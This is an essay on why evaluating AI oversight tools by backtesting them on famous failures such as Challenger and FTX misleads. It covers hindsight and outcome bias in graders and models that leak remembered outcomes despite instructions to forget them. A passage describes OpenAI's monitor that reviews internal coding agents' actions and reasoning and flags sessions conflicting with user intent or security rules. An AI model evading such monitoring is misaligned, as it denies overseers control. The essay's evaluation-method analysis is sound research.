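# Why evaluating AI oversight tools on famous historical failures misleads

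## The argument from famous failures and the terms needed to test it

An AI oversight tool is an AI system that warns or advises people responsible for supervising an activity, such as the board that clears a rocket for launch, a company's auditors, intelligence analysts, a regulator or the staff of an AI laboratory. It is a kind of decision aid that takes in documents or data and produces a warning, a probability or a critique, but a person still makes the decision.

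Anyone thinking of adopting an AI oversight tool wants to know whether it would notice trouble in time. An obvious way to find out is a backtest, which runs the tool on past cases whose outcome the tester already knows. People tend to choose famous cases, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the attack on Pearl Harbor and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If the tool warns, the tester infers that it would have helped then and will help next time. That inference rests on several assumptions, and a tool of no practical use can pass the test.

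Tools of this kind already exist in several fields. In aviation, Congress questioned the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in January 2025. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, said the agency takes in "tens of millions of pieces" of safety data and now uses machine learning and language modelling to scan incident reports for areas of concern. In intelligence, the research agency IARPA launched the REASON programme in 2023. Bokhari writes in *LLMs to Fill the Void* that REASON's software points analysts to evidence they have not yet considered, including evidence against their view, and compares competing explanations to expose gaps in their reasoning.

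The third example is a monitor that OpenAI runs over the coding agents its own staff use, described in IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). After each session ends, a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews the agent's actions and internal reasoning. It flags sessions for human review if the agent's behaviour seems to conflict with the user's intent or the company's security rules. More ambitious tools are still only proposals. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), for instance, describes a service that would return an expert-quality forecast as easily as a search engine returns a page.

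### The argument in use

In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, faculty members at the US Army Command and General Staff College, make a strong version of the argument. They begin with "Historical failures, from the Challenger disaster to the Bay of Pigs invasion", in which organisations suppressed the criticism that might have saved them. They propose an AI "Chief Skeptic" that makes its users weigh rival hypotheses and state their confidence in numbers. They claim that before the Iraq War it "would have systematically dismantled the case for WMD", and that at Theranos, the blood-testing company whose technology never worked, it would have been "the one incorruptible voice in the room". The essay describes a design but does not report running any system on these cases.

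Bokhari's policy memo, written for a fellowship at George Washington University, begins with a different list of failures: Pearl Harbor, the Korean War, the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the attacks of September 11. Bokhari presents large language models (LLMs) as "the best current solution to fill the forecasting void" that these failures exposed. But the memo proposes a more modest role for the models, in which they would take over much of the sorting and drafting so that analysts had more time to forecast. This might well be a good idea, but its merit depends on how analysts use that time, which has little to do with Pearl Harbor.

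The same argument appears in technical writing. *Harness as an Asset* (2026), a paper on a software framework for AI agents, cites Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX as cases where engineers understood a risk but could not resist schedule pressure. It says the framework "structurally addresses this behavioral vulnerability" because the software rejects any product that breaks a fixed set of rules and requires the team to record a formal decision before continuing.

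Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that governments and leading AI companies should see early how good AI advice could become, so that they start to invest and prepare. On this view, a striking demonstration can "wake people up" even if the method behind it does not carry over to later systems. The essay leaves open whether demonstrations would persuade anyone who already has a general impression of how capable the models are. A demonstration on a famous failure is much better suited to persuading people that a kind of tool deserves investment than to establishing that a given tool works.

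### ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX

Gregory Gadzinski and Vito Liuzzi went further than the advocates by testing a model on a real failure, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in 2022 because of fraud (Ledoux and Smaili, 2024, *Cryptocurrency frauds*). In *ChatGPT: a Canary in the Coal Mine or a Parrot in the Echo Chamber?* (2024), they asked whether ChatGPT could give early warning of such a fraud and identify its red flags. They tested the harder case in which no financial information about the company is available, which is realistic because a private exchange publishes few accounts for outsiders to check.

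The study compared ChatGPT alone with ChatGPT given additional material. Alone, it was "no better than informed human beings" at detecting fraud at private exchanges like FTX, according to findings listed on the alumni site of Gadzinski and Liuzzi's university (2025). Adding "substantiated evidence" raised its accuracy. Gadzinski and Liuzzi concluded that the gains come from the interaction between researcher and model, in which the researcher has to supply the right amount of knowledge about the domain and about cause and effect. The study does not oversell the tool, since its main result is lukewarm.

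The implications of that result for oversight depend heavily on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The announcements of the study omit the version of ChatGPT, its cutoff, the prompts and the answers. The version matters because some of the candidate models have cutoffs before the collapse and others after it. OpenAI lists a cutoff of September 2021 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, October 2023 for GPT-4o mini and December 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo, and all three models were available before the study appeared in October 2024.

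A model's training cutoff can greatly affect its verdict on a famous failure, as an example from 2023 shows. In *As crypto embraces A.I., a major exchange scraps ChatGPT integration*, Schwartz (2023) asked ChatGPT a customer's question, whether FTX was a trusted exchange. The model, whose training data ended in September 2021, replied that FTX was "generally considered a reputable and trusted cryptocurrency exchange". FTX had by then been bankrupt for about half a year. The answer was terrible advice for a customer. It was also a miss as a backtest, though an uncontaminated one. A model with a 2023 cutoff could have called FTX a fraud by repeating news reports from its training data.

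Gadzinski and Liuzzi's model matched informed people on a company with no published accounts. That is a respectable result if the model's training data ended before FTX collapsed, but a rather poor one if the data included the collapse. The comparison also depends on whether those people knew the outcome. The added evidence raises a similar difficulty. Material that investigators established after the bankruptcy would make almost any reader more accurate. Material from before it would be a fairer input, but Gadzinski and Liuzzi would still have selected it when everyone knew what had gone wrong at FTX.

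### Five premises

Inferring "the tool will help those who oversee the next risky activity" from "the tool warned about a famous failure" requires the following assumptions.

1. The output was a real warning, and not one that somebody read into it afterwards.
2. The tool did not know the outcome.
3. The file it processed resembles what people had then.
4. The case resembles those the tool will meet, and the tool stays quiet on sound ones.
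5. People would have acted on the warning.

The first premise is easy to overlook because a warning looks obvious once the disaster is known. A language model asked to review a risky plan will usually return a page of concerns, and one of them may match what later happened. Whether the page was a warning depends on how prominent that concern was among the others and whether a reader at the time would have taken the page as a reason to stop. The Chief Skeptic has no such page to inspect, because Woolley and McConnell wrote the machine's lines themselves.

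The second premise is hard to guarantee for any case that might be in a model's training data, famous or not. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) compared 109 company earnings calls that preceded a restatement (a correction of published accounts) with 218 matched calls from firms with no restatement on record. A language model that processed the transcripts with names masked ranked the troubled firm above its matched controls about two times in three, a score of 0.665 where chance is 0.5. Given only the firm's name and the date of the call, it scored 0.651. The model was released in 2026, after the restatements, so its training data may have included some of the outcomes, and it may also have drawn on general knowledge of which firms are shaky. Most of these restatements never made headlines, whereas FTX was in the news for months.

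The third premise concerns the file. Overseers work from whatever has reached them by the decision date, much of it irrelevant and some of it wrong, whereas a tester usually works from a summary that someone wrote to explain the failure. For the FTX study, this raises the question of where the "substantiated evidence" came from.

A demonstration on one failure supports neither of the fourth premise's two claims. Famous failures may differ from others in the ways that made them famous. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which uses Challenger and other well-documented disasters to study how organisations drift into accepting risk, states that its cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". Nor does the demonstration show that the adviser would stay quiet about sound companies. The Chief Skeptic would have asked Theranos for peer-reviewed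 clinical trial results, which neither Theranos nor many honest young medical companies could have produced. An adviser that raises the same objection to all of them does not help the investor identify the fraud.

It is also uncertain whether anyone would have acted on a tool's warning. Managers overruled the engineers who objected to the Challenger launch, so it is not clear what a second warning from a machine would have added. The collision near Washington is a more recent and contested example. Safety investigators blamed, among other things, the FAA's failure to monitor and act on risks in that airspace, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA's Failure to Act on Safety Risks Blamed for Midair Collision* (2026). In testimony prepared for Congress that May, quoted in Insurance Journal's *FAA Admits Failure to Act on Warnings Before Jet-Copter Collision* (2026), the agency's head said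 that "the issue was not a lack of data" and blamed a failure to turn the data into action. Rocheleau had earlier said that the sheer volume of data was part of the problem. If he was right, software that sorts incident reports addresses a real cause of the accident, but if the later account is better, the software could work perfectly and the aircraft might still have collided.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them. If someone gave each premise a probability of 0.8 and treated them as independent, the probability that all five are true would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. The premises are probably not independent, and nobody has measured their probabilities, so the figure only illustrates how quickly confidence falls when an argument needs several premises. A false premise would show that the demonstration was poor evidence, but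 the tool might still prove excellent in a proper test.

### What a tool is worth, and how to measure it

The quantity that matters to a buyer is the expected harm that the tool averts over all the cases it reviews, minus the cost of its false alarms and of the time spent on review. For *N* cases this is

V = N × [ b × s × a × H − (1 − b) × f × C − R ]

Here *b* is the share of cases heading for failure, *s* is the share of those cases that the tool flags, and *a* is the share of correct alerts that lead people to avert a failure they would otherwise have let happen. The definition of *a* deliberately gives the tool no credit for failures that its users would have caught anyway. *H* is the harm from one failure, *f* is the share of sound cases that the tool flags, *C* is the cost of one false alarm, and *R* is the cost of running the tool and reading its output on one case.

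Several of these terms have standard names. Suppose a tool reviews 1,000 projects, 50 of which are heading for failure. It flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 sound ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (*s*) | Share of cases heading for failure that the tool flags | 40 / 50 = 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate (*f*) | Share of sound cases that the tool flags | 95 / 950 = 0.10 |
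| Base rate (*b*) | Share of all reviewed cases that are heading for failure | 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 |
| Precision | Share of the tool's alerts that are correct | 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30 |
| Brier score | Mean squared difference between forecast probability and outcome (1 for failure, 0 otherwise); lower is better | Forecasts of 0.8 for one failure and one sound case: (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34 |

With invented prices, a failure in this example costs $2 million, a false alarm $20,000 and each review $1,000. If one correct alert in four averts a failure, the tool averts 10 failures, worth $20 million. Subtracting $1.9 million for false alarms and $1 million for review leaves $17.1 million. If people ignore every alert, the tool averts no failures and still costs $2.9 million.

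A demonstration on one famous failure is evidence about only one of these terms. It suggests that *s* is above zero, but only if the first three premises hold. A tool that flags every project has a sensitivity of 1 and will pass any test made up only of failures. At the prices above, it would still be worth $5 million, but only if reviewers kept acting on one in four correct alerts when every project carried a warning. If they acted on fewer than one in five, the tool would lose money.

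Using the Brier score does not fix this kind of test. On a single case that failed, a forecast of certain disaster gets the best possible score, so the most alarmist tool does best. With many cases the score becomes informative, provided there is a baseline to compare it with. In the example, a forecaster who gave every project the same 5% chance of failure would score 0.0475, which looks much better than the 0.34 in the table, even though the forecaster did not distinguish between projects at all.

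Including sound cases makes a test much more informative, but it requires deciding what counts as an alert. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) gave seven language models and 1,201 people the same role, advising an investor on schemes that ranged from index funds to outright frauds. The models never endorsed a fraud in their first reply, whereas people did so 13 to 14% of the time. The models also endorsed only 44.1% of the legitimate low-risk investments, against 78.3% for people. If every withheld endorsement counts as an alert, the models have a sensitivity of 1.00 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.56, while people have roughly 0.86 and 0.22. If only explicit warnings count, the models' false-alarm rate is much lower, because they gave almost none about the low-risk funds. A test on the frauds alone would not have shown how much the false-alarm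 rate depends on the definition of an alert.

The designer of such an experiment chooses the base rate. Half of Powdthavee's conversations with the models concerned frauds, and a third of the earnings calls that Efe and colleagues collected preceded a restatement. Both proportions are sensible for comparing troubled cases with sound ones. But a precision calculated from either sample would apply only to that sample's mix of cases, and a buyer would have to recalculate it for the mix that the tool will review.

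## How knowing the outcome changes the judgement of a warning

In a backtest, someone has to decide whether the text the tool produced was a warning. When the test uses a famous failure, that person nearly always knows the outcome. Psychologists have studied two ways this knowledge distorts judgement.

Hindsight bias means judging an event to have been more predictable than it was because one knows that it happened. Experimenters measure it by giving two groups the same file, telling only one group the outcome, and asking both how probable that outcome was beforehand. The bias is the amount by which the informed group's estimate exceeds the other group's. Outcome bias means judging a decision or advice by how things turned out rather than by what people knew at the time.

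Suppose a tool recommends an operation that everyone agrees kills 8% of patients, and the patient dies. A reviewer who now calls the recommendation bad but still puts the risk at 8% shows outcome bias but not hindsight bias, which would have raised their estimate of the risk.

### Fischhoff's experiments on outcome knowledge

The founding experiments date from 1975, and the original paper is reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar episode, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different one of the outcomes as true, so three of these groups read a false ending.

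In one run of the Gurkha case, students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while students who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21.3% without an ending and 38.4% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six comparisons of this kind on four episodes, and the effect appeared in all 24 possible instances, with an average rise of 10.8 percentage points.

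The students also rated how relevant each sentence of the passage was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale, which is close to what a grader does with a list of risks. One sentence said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Its average rating was 4.28 among students who were given no ending, 5.78 among those who read that the British won, and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the same effect in the study of Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

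Graders who try to set the outcome aside may still be influenced by it. Fischhoff asked 80 students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points above those of students who had read no ending, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8. Another 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending overestimated by 8.7 points. Graders face much the same task when they judge whether a reader at the time would have taken the tool's output as a reason to stop.

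Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), repeated the "ignore the ending" experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12. The other failure has almost the same subject and result, and the two may share data.

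Reviews of the wider literature find that knowing an outcome modestly raises people's estimates of how likely it was. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and rating it more likely, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. The effect varied with familiarity with the task, and general-knowledge questions produced unusually large biases. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than roughly 65% of those who do not.

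### Identical decisions with good and bad results

Fischhoff's students judged probabilities, but isolating outcome bias requires fixing the probabilities and varying only the result. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) did this in five experiments. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of those who have it. The decision scored 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

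The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the text revealed. Baron and Hershey therefore moved to gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man's decision to give up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome of the rejected option mattered too. If he took the safe $200, his decision scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Testing on disasters probably favors a tool that advises caution in the same way, since everyone knows how the risky option ended.

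Two of the experiments concern trust in the decision maker, which is closer to a buyer's problem. In one, participants predicted a physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Their predictions were 3.4 points lower after bad outcomes, even though the analysis excluded people who thought outcomes should count.

In one experiment, 111 students decided whether to let a classmate choose card decks on their behalf. A red card won money for both of them. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck holds many black cards. So the classmate who lost the first draw had made a better decision than the one who won it. Yet of the 29 students who saw the classmate lose both draws, 12 became less willing to delegate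 and only 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who saw two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

The samples were small, but the main result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, well above the original estimate. Baron and Hershey's students had rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Someone who grades a tool on Challenger sees only one ending, like the participants in the 2023 study. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count, so a grader's sincere commitment to fairness offers little protection.

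### Judging a precaution before and after a flood

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) most closely resembles an oversight tool's situation, because its participants judged whether a risk justified a precaution. Seventy-six Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 a year for an operator to watch the bridge through the winter and raise it if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1,000,000, so the operator was worth the money if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

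One group heard the evidence in a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The others heard the same witnesses in a civil trial, after the city had declined to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge instructed them to estimate the probability from the information available when the city made its decision. In the planning hearing, 24% wanted to hire the operator, while 57% of those in the trial held that the city should have done so.

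About a quarter of the people deciding at the time would therefore have agreed with a tool that recommended an operator, but more than half of the people grading it later would have thought it right. This gap is much larger than the modest average in the reviews suggests. One reason may be that the verdict was all-or-nothing, as it is when a tool is judged to have either warned of a failure or missed it. Many participants put the chance of a flood at 5% or 15%, on either side of the 10% threshold, so a small shift in opinion was enough to reverse a verdict.

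The study is an imperfect guide to grading because its participants were students who judged alone, and because a trial, unlike a planning hearing, invites people to assign blame. However, later experiments on negligence support its finding. Bigus and Georgiou, who review them, report that people who know of the harm find it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent, and that the bias grows with the severity of the harm, which is high in most famous failures.

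Kamin and Rachlinski also tested a remedy for hindsight bias. In a second version of the trial, the judge warned that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked participants to think of how events might have gone differently. The warning made no difference, and 56% still found the city liable, against 58% without it. Earlier studies they review found that urging people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers or alerting them to the bias did not help either. Some studies reduced the bias by making people write down reasons other outcomes could have occurred, or list the facts in favour of each outcome, but no known technique removed it completely. A test organiser could require graders to do this written exercise before marking an output, although hiding the outcome from them would deal with the cause.

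### How a list of risks earns credit

These experiments measured how people judge odds, decisions and precautions, not how they grade a tool's output. But both biases can affect how people grade the page of concerns that a language model usually returns, particularly when it lists twenty risks in general terms without ranking them.

In an invented case, a hospital group plans to move its patient records to new software over one weekend. An AI oversight tool lists twenty risks, including the four in the table. The columns show how a grader might judge each risk after each of three outcomes.

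| Item on the list | Ending A: allergy records vanish in the transfer and a patient is harmed | Ending B: the supplier goes bankrupt and support stops | Ending C: the move goes smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Some records may not transfer completely | Direct hit | Routine caution | Routine caution |
| 9. Staff may have too little time for training | Explains why nobody noticed sooner | Routine caution | Routine caution |
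| 13. The plan depends on a single supplier | Routine caution | Direct hit | Routine caution |
| 17. Poor communication between teams could delay the response to problems | Explains why the harm spread | Explains why there was no fallback | Routine caution |
| Verdict on the tool | It warned | It warned | Nobody grades it, or it looks alarmist |

The list is the same in every column. Before the move, the board had twenty concerns of apparently equal weight. If it had time to look into three and picked them at random, it had a 15% chance of including item 4. Under ending A, the grader gives the tool full credit for item 4, a warning the board would probably not have followed up.

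Hindsight bias affects which item the grader picks out. Once the grader knows about the missing allergy records, item 4 seems to stand out from the list, much as the sentence about the British officers stood out to students who had read that the British won. Outcome bias then affects the grader's verdict on the tool, because a tool that advised caution before a disaster looks like a good adviser even if its reasons were poor.

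A long list would do well even without either bias. If each of twenty items has a 10% chance of loosely matching whatever goes wrong, and the matches are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With a 5% chance per item, it is about 64%. Real items overlap, which lowers these figures, but vague wording raises each item's chance of matching. Item 17 would fit almost any failure in a large organisation, including most of the famous ones. If the tool prints it as often for sound projects, it doesn't help distinguish them from failing ones, and neither does the Chief Skeptic's request for clinical trial results.

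The biases can also count against an adviser. A tool that correctly puts a risk at 8% will look wrong in the 8% of cases where the event happens. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn of an earthquake that killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. An appeal court later cleared the scientists, and *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) treats the original verdict as an example of hindsight bias. Knowing the outcome favours tools that list every danger over tools that give accurate low probabilities, so a vendor who expects a test on famous failures has a reason to build a tool that lists every danger.

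### When an outcome is fair evidence

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019) that it is often rational to think an event was more foreseeable after learning that it happened. On Hedden's account, the outcome is evidence of what information people had at the time, which a later judge may not fully know, and of how strongly that information pointed to the outcome. Judges are never certain that they have weighed the evidence correctly, and if the event then occurs, they are more likely to have set its probability too low than too high.

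Parts of this argument have support from psychology and law. Fischhoff accepts that someone who has studied several similar wars may properly learn from the result of another, and Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be a clue to what a decision maker knew. According to *Finding Error*, a law article, a court is right to treat an accident as some evidence that the defendant thought it likely if the defendant was in a position to know the danger and now has reason not to be fully open. *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation* describes a more recent view among psychologists that hindsight bias results from a useful process of updating knowledge.

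A grader who is unsure how strong a warning was can revise that judgement after learning the outcome without making a mistake. Suppose the grader reads a page of output and finds it equally plausible that the page justified a 10% or a 30% estimate of failure, which averages to 20%. The project then fails. Failure is three times as likely under the 30% reading, so the grader should now give that reading a probability of 0.75, which raises the average to 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%. If the project had succeeded, the same reasoning would have lowered the average to 18.75%.

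These rational changes would still spoil the test. If a tool printed the same page for every project, and a different person graded each one, graders who reason this way would give the page 25% where the project failed and 18.75% where it succeeded. The tool would appear to distinguish failing projects from sound ones, but only because the graders knew the outcomes. A test of a tool has to keep the grade independent of the outcome, even if every grader is perfectly rational.

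Hedden's point about missing information also applies less here than in a courtroom. A defendant may conceal what they knew, but a grader can read the file the tool was given and the output it produced. To find out whether a reader at the time would have taken the page as a warning, the tester can show it to readers who do not know the outcome and see what they do, rather than infer the strength of the warning from the disaster.

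The argument does not apply to pure outcome bias, where the odds are already known. If a fair roulette wheel fixes the odds of winning a bet at 80%, the result of one spin gives no information about those odds or about whether the bet was a good choice. A grader who thinks better of a tool because a gamble with known odds succeeded has learned nothing about the tool.

### Language models as graders

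Testers often use a language model as the grader because it is cheap and can process thousands of outputs. Research has not settled whether such graders show the same shift as people, and has mostly looked at other faults. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) examined six, including a preference for longer answers and for majority opinions, but did not test the effect of knowing an outcome. It found that models that reason before answering are less prone to all six. The preference for length still matters here, because a judge that has it will tend to favour a list of twenty risks over a list of three.

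Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, adapted the classic hindsight experiment for models. The test used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely an outcome was from the situation alone. In a separate session, with no memory of the first, it learned that the outcome had occurred and had to estimate the likelihood as if it didn't know. A person would typically give a higher estimate the second time.

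The models gave slightly lower estimates. Jhang ran the formal test on four configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high effort. The estimates fell in all four, by at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points depending on the configuration. Jhang had planned to test for a rise, and so reports the fall only as a descriptive result. Its cause is unclear, and these public test items may have been in the models' training data.

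The wording of the request also mattered. When Jhang dropped the instruction to ignore the outcome but still asked for a reconstructed prediction, estimates rose by 3.9 points in Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. Asking the high-effort Gemini for five weighted estimates instead of one raised its hindsight shift by about four points. The instruction seems to have some effect on models, whereas it had almost none on Fischhoff's students. But a model is hard to rely on as a grader if its bias changes with the answer format.

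By contrast, Jhang, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found shifts consistent with human hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines. The two results may be compatible. A clinical timeline contains many details whose importance is open to interpretation, so knowing the outcome can change which of them seem to matter, while a one-sentence situation has much less to reinterpret. If this explanation is right, the clinical result is the better guide to grading, because a case file or a list of twenty risks is more like a timeline. But the explanation is only a guess, and in both studies the models judged events, not somebody else's warnings.

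Testers can use Fischhoff's design to measure how much knowing the outcome shifts their own grader's marks. They would give the grader the same output with the true ending, with a false ending and with no ending, and compare the marks. If the marks change with the ending, the grader is not fit for the test. The method also works for human graders if the case is obscure or invented. It does not work for the Challenger disaster, because any grader will recognise the case whatever ending the tester supplies, and the tool under test may well recognise it too.

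## Models that already know what happened

The training data of any general-purpose language model almost certainly includes the findings of the official inquiry into the Challenger disaster, the engineers' later interviews and forty years of articles about both. The second premise, that the tool did not know the outcome, is therefore false for most famous failures. Leakage is information from after the decision date that reaches the tool during a backtest. The practical questions are how much leakage improves the output and whether the tester can prevent it.

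### How an outcome gets into a model

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and each wrong prediction slightly adjusts its numerical weights. Thousands of accounts of Challenger describe a cold morning, rubber seals in the booster joints and the loss of the shuttle soon after launch. After training on enough of these accounts, the model assigns a higher probability to words about disaster when a text mentions cold and seals. The weights don't store the event as a dated entry that a tester could delete.

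These accounts also explain the disaster. Before the launch, the seals were one of the managers' many concerns, but almost everything written since puts them first. A model trained on the later accounts learns which detail mattered as well as what happened. It can then rank the seals as the top risk without mentioning an explosion, and the ranking looks like careful analysis of the file.

Fame makes this worse because a famous failure produces far more accounts, most of which agree on the cause. An obscure accounting correction may leave a filing and a short news item, neither of which covers the missed warning signs in detail.

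Knowledge of an event's consequences also seems harder to suppress than knowledge that it happened. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instructed three models to answer as though their knowledge ended on an earlier date. When a question asked directly about a later fact, such as who was president, the models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. When it asked about something that a later event had altered, they switched only 19.2% of the time. For example, a model answering as of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, since nobody then knew that a pandemic would delay them to 2021. Reviewing the Challenger file is more like the Olympics question, because the tester asks which risks deserve attention, and the loss of the shuttle has shaped what the model learned about that.

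### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after the decision date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on nine models, using 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus forecasting tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' stated training cutoffs, so every model could have seen the answers in training. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so in principle no model had seen the answers.

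Each model gave probabilities with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Li and colleagues call it "simulated ignorance" when a model has probably seen the answer and has to ignore it, and "true ignorance" when it has never seen the answer. If the instruction worked, Brier scores would be about the same in both states.

Without an instruction to forget what they knew, the models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have seen. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap when the models were free to use what they knew, but made little difference when they were told to forget it.

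The models' reasoning contained few references to anything after the cutoff date. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check for such references, and it found none in 98.8% of the reasoning from the three models specially trained to reason, and none in 98.2% from the other six. Yet the three reasoning models gained more from the answers they had seen, with a gap of 0.097 against 0.067 for the others. GPT-4o probably didn't miss obvious references, since human annotators agreed with 94% of its verdicts on a sample of 36.

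In one of the study's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to say whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, suggested a rough starting point of 10 to 20%, and answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. A careful forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have written the same thing, so a reader can't tell from the text whether the model knew. The leak became visible only in the average over many questions, and a backtest on one famous failure doesn't include enough questions to average.

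By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models were better at answering as if they didn't know about later events. On questions like the one about the Olympics, DeepSeek-R1 gave the earlier answer about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, while GPT-4o managed 20% at most. The two findings may be compatible. A model that reasons well can work out what someone in 2018 would have said about the Olympics, because the Games follow a four-year cycle. Most forecasting questions have no earlier answer that can be worked out this way, and even a slight influence from knowing the outcome is enough to improve a probability estimate. Ranking the risks of a launch is probably more like forecasting.

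#### Were the later questions harder?

Li and colleagues tested whether the models did worse on later questions only because those questions were harder. They used questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. DeepSeek's advantage disappeared on questions that neither model had seen, where it scored 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly around its own cutoff rather than on a shared date.

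In the first two weeks after each question opened, human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. That difference of 0.011 is much smaller than the models' remaining gap after the instruction, which averaged at least 0.064 in each group.

This mostly answers the objection, but it does not prove that the models recalled outcomes. A model trained on text from late 2024 also knows more of the background to that quarter's questions, such as who was negotiating and what had already failed. Comparing two models with different cutoffs cannot separate the effect of this background from the effect of knowing the answer. The distinction matters little for a backtest, because a tool reviewing a live decision will have neither advantage from its training.

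#### Geopolitics, business and company earnings

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. These figures imply original gaps of about 0.11 and 0.17, so memory had helped the models in both fields, but they could largely set it aside only for business questions. Li and colleagues suggest that models encode heavily covered events, such as elections, more deeply. They did not measure coverage, so this remains a hypothesis, but if it is right, Pearl Harbor and Challenger are among the worst cases for an instruction to forget.

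However, knowing an outcome does not always improve a model's output. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies. The model came close to the true figure 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of the time for results published after its knowledge ended. It was then given financial documents from before each quarter and asked to forecast the same earnings. Its errors were larger in the later period, but the increase was no greater than that of an older model that had seen neither set of results.

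Earnings figures may be too obscure to influence a forecast, or the documents may have given the model better information. The same study did find that several models were less accurate at ranking US shares by expected return for months after their knowledge cutoffs. A tester therefore has to measure leakage on the task the tool will perform, because the presence of an outcome in the weights does not show how much it helps.

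### Moving a crisis to another date

A tester with only one case can change the date on the file and see whether the output changes. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) applied this idea in an audit of 15 models. Each model received monthly snapshots of US economic statistics, containing only figures published by that month, and proposed eight trading ideas with a direction for each. Jia measured how much more often a model predicted falling markets in 11 crisis months, including September 2008 and March 2020, than in 36 calm ones.

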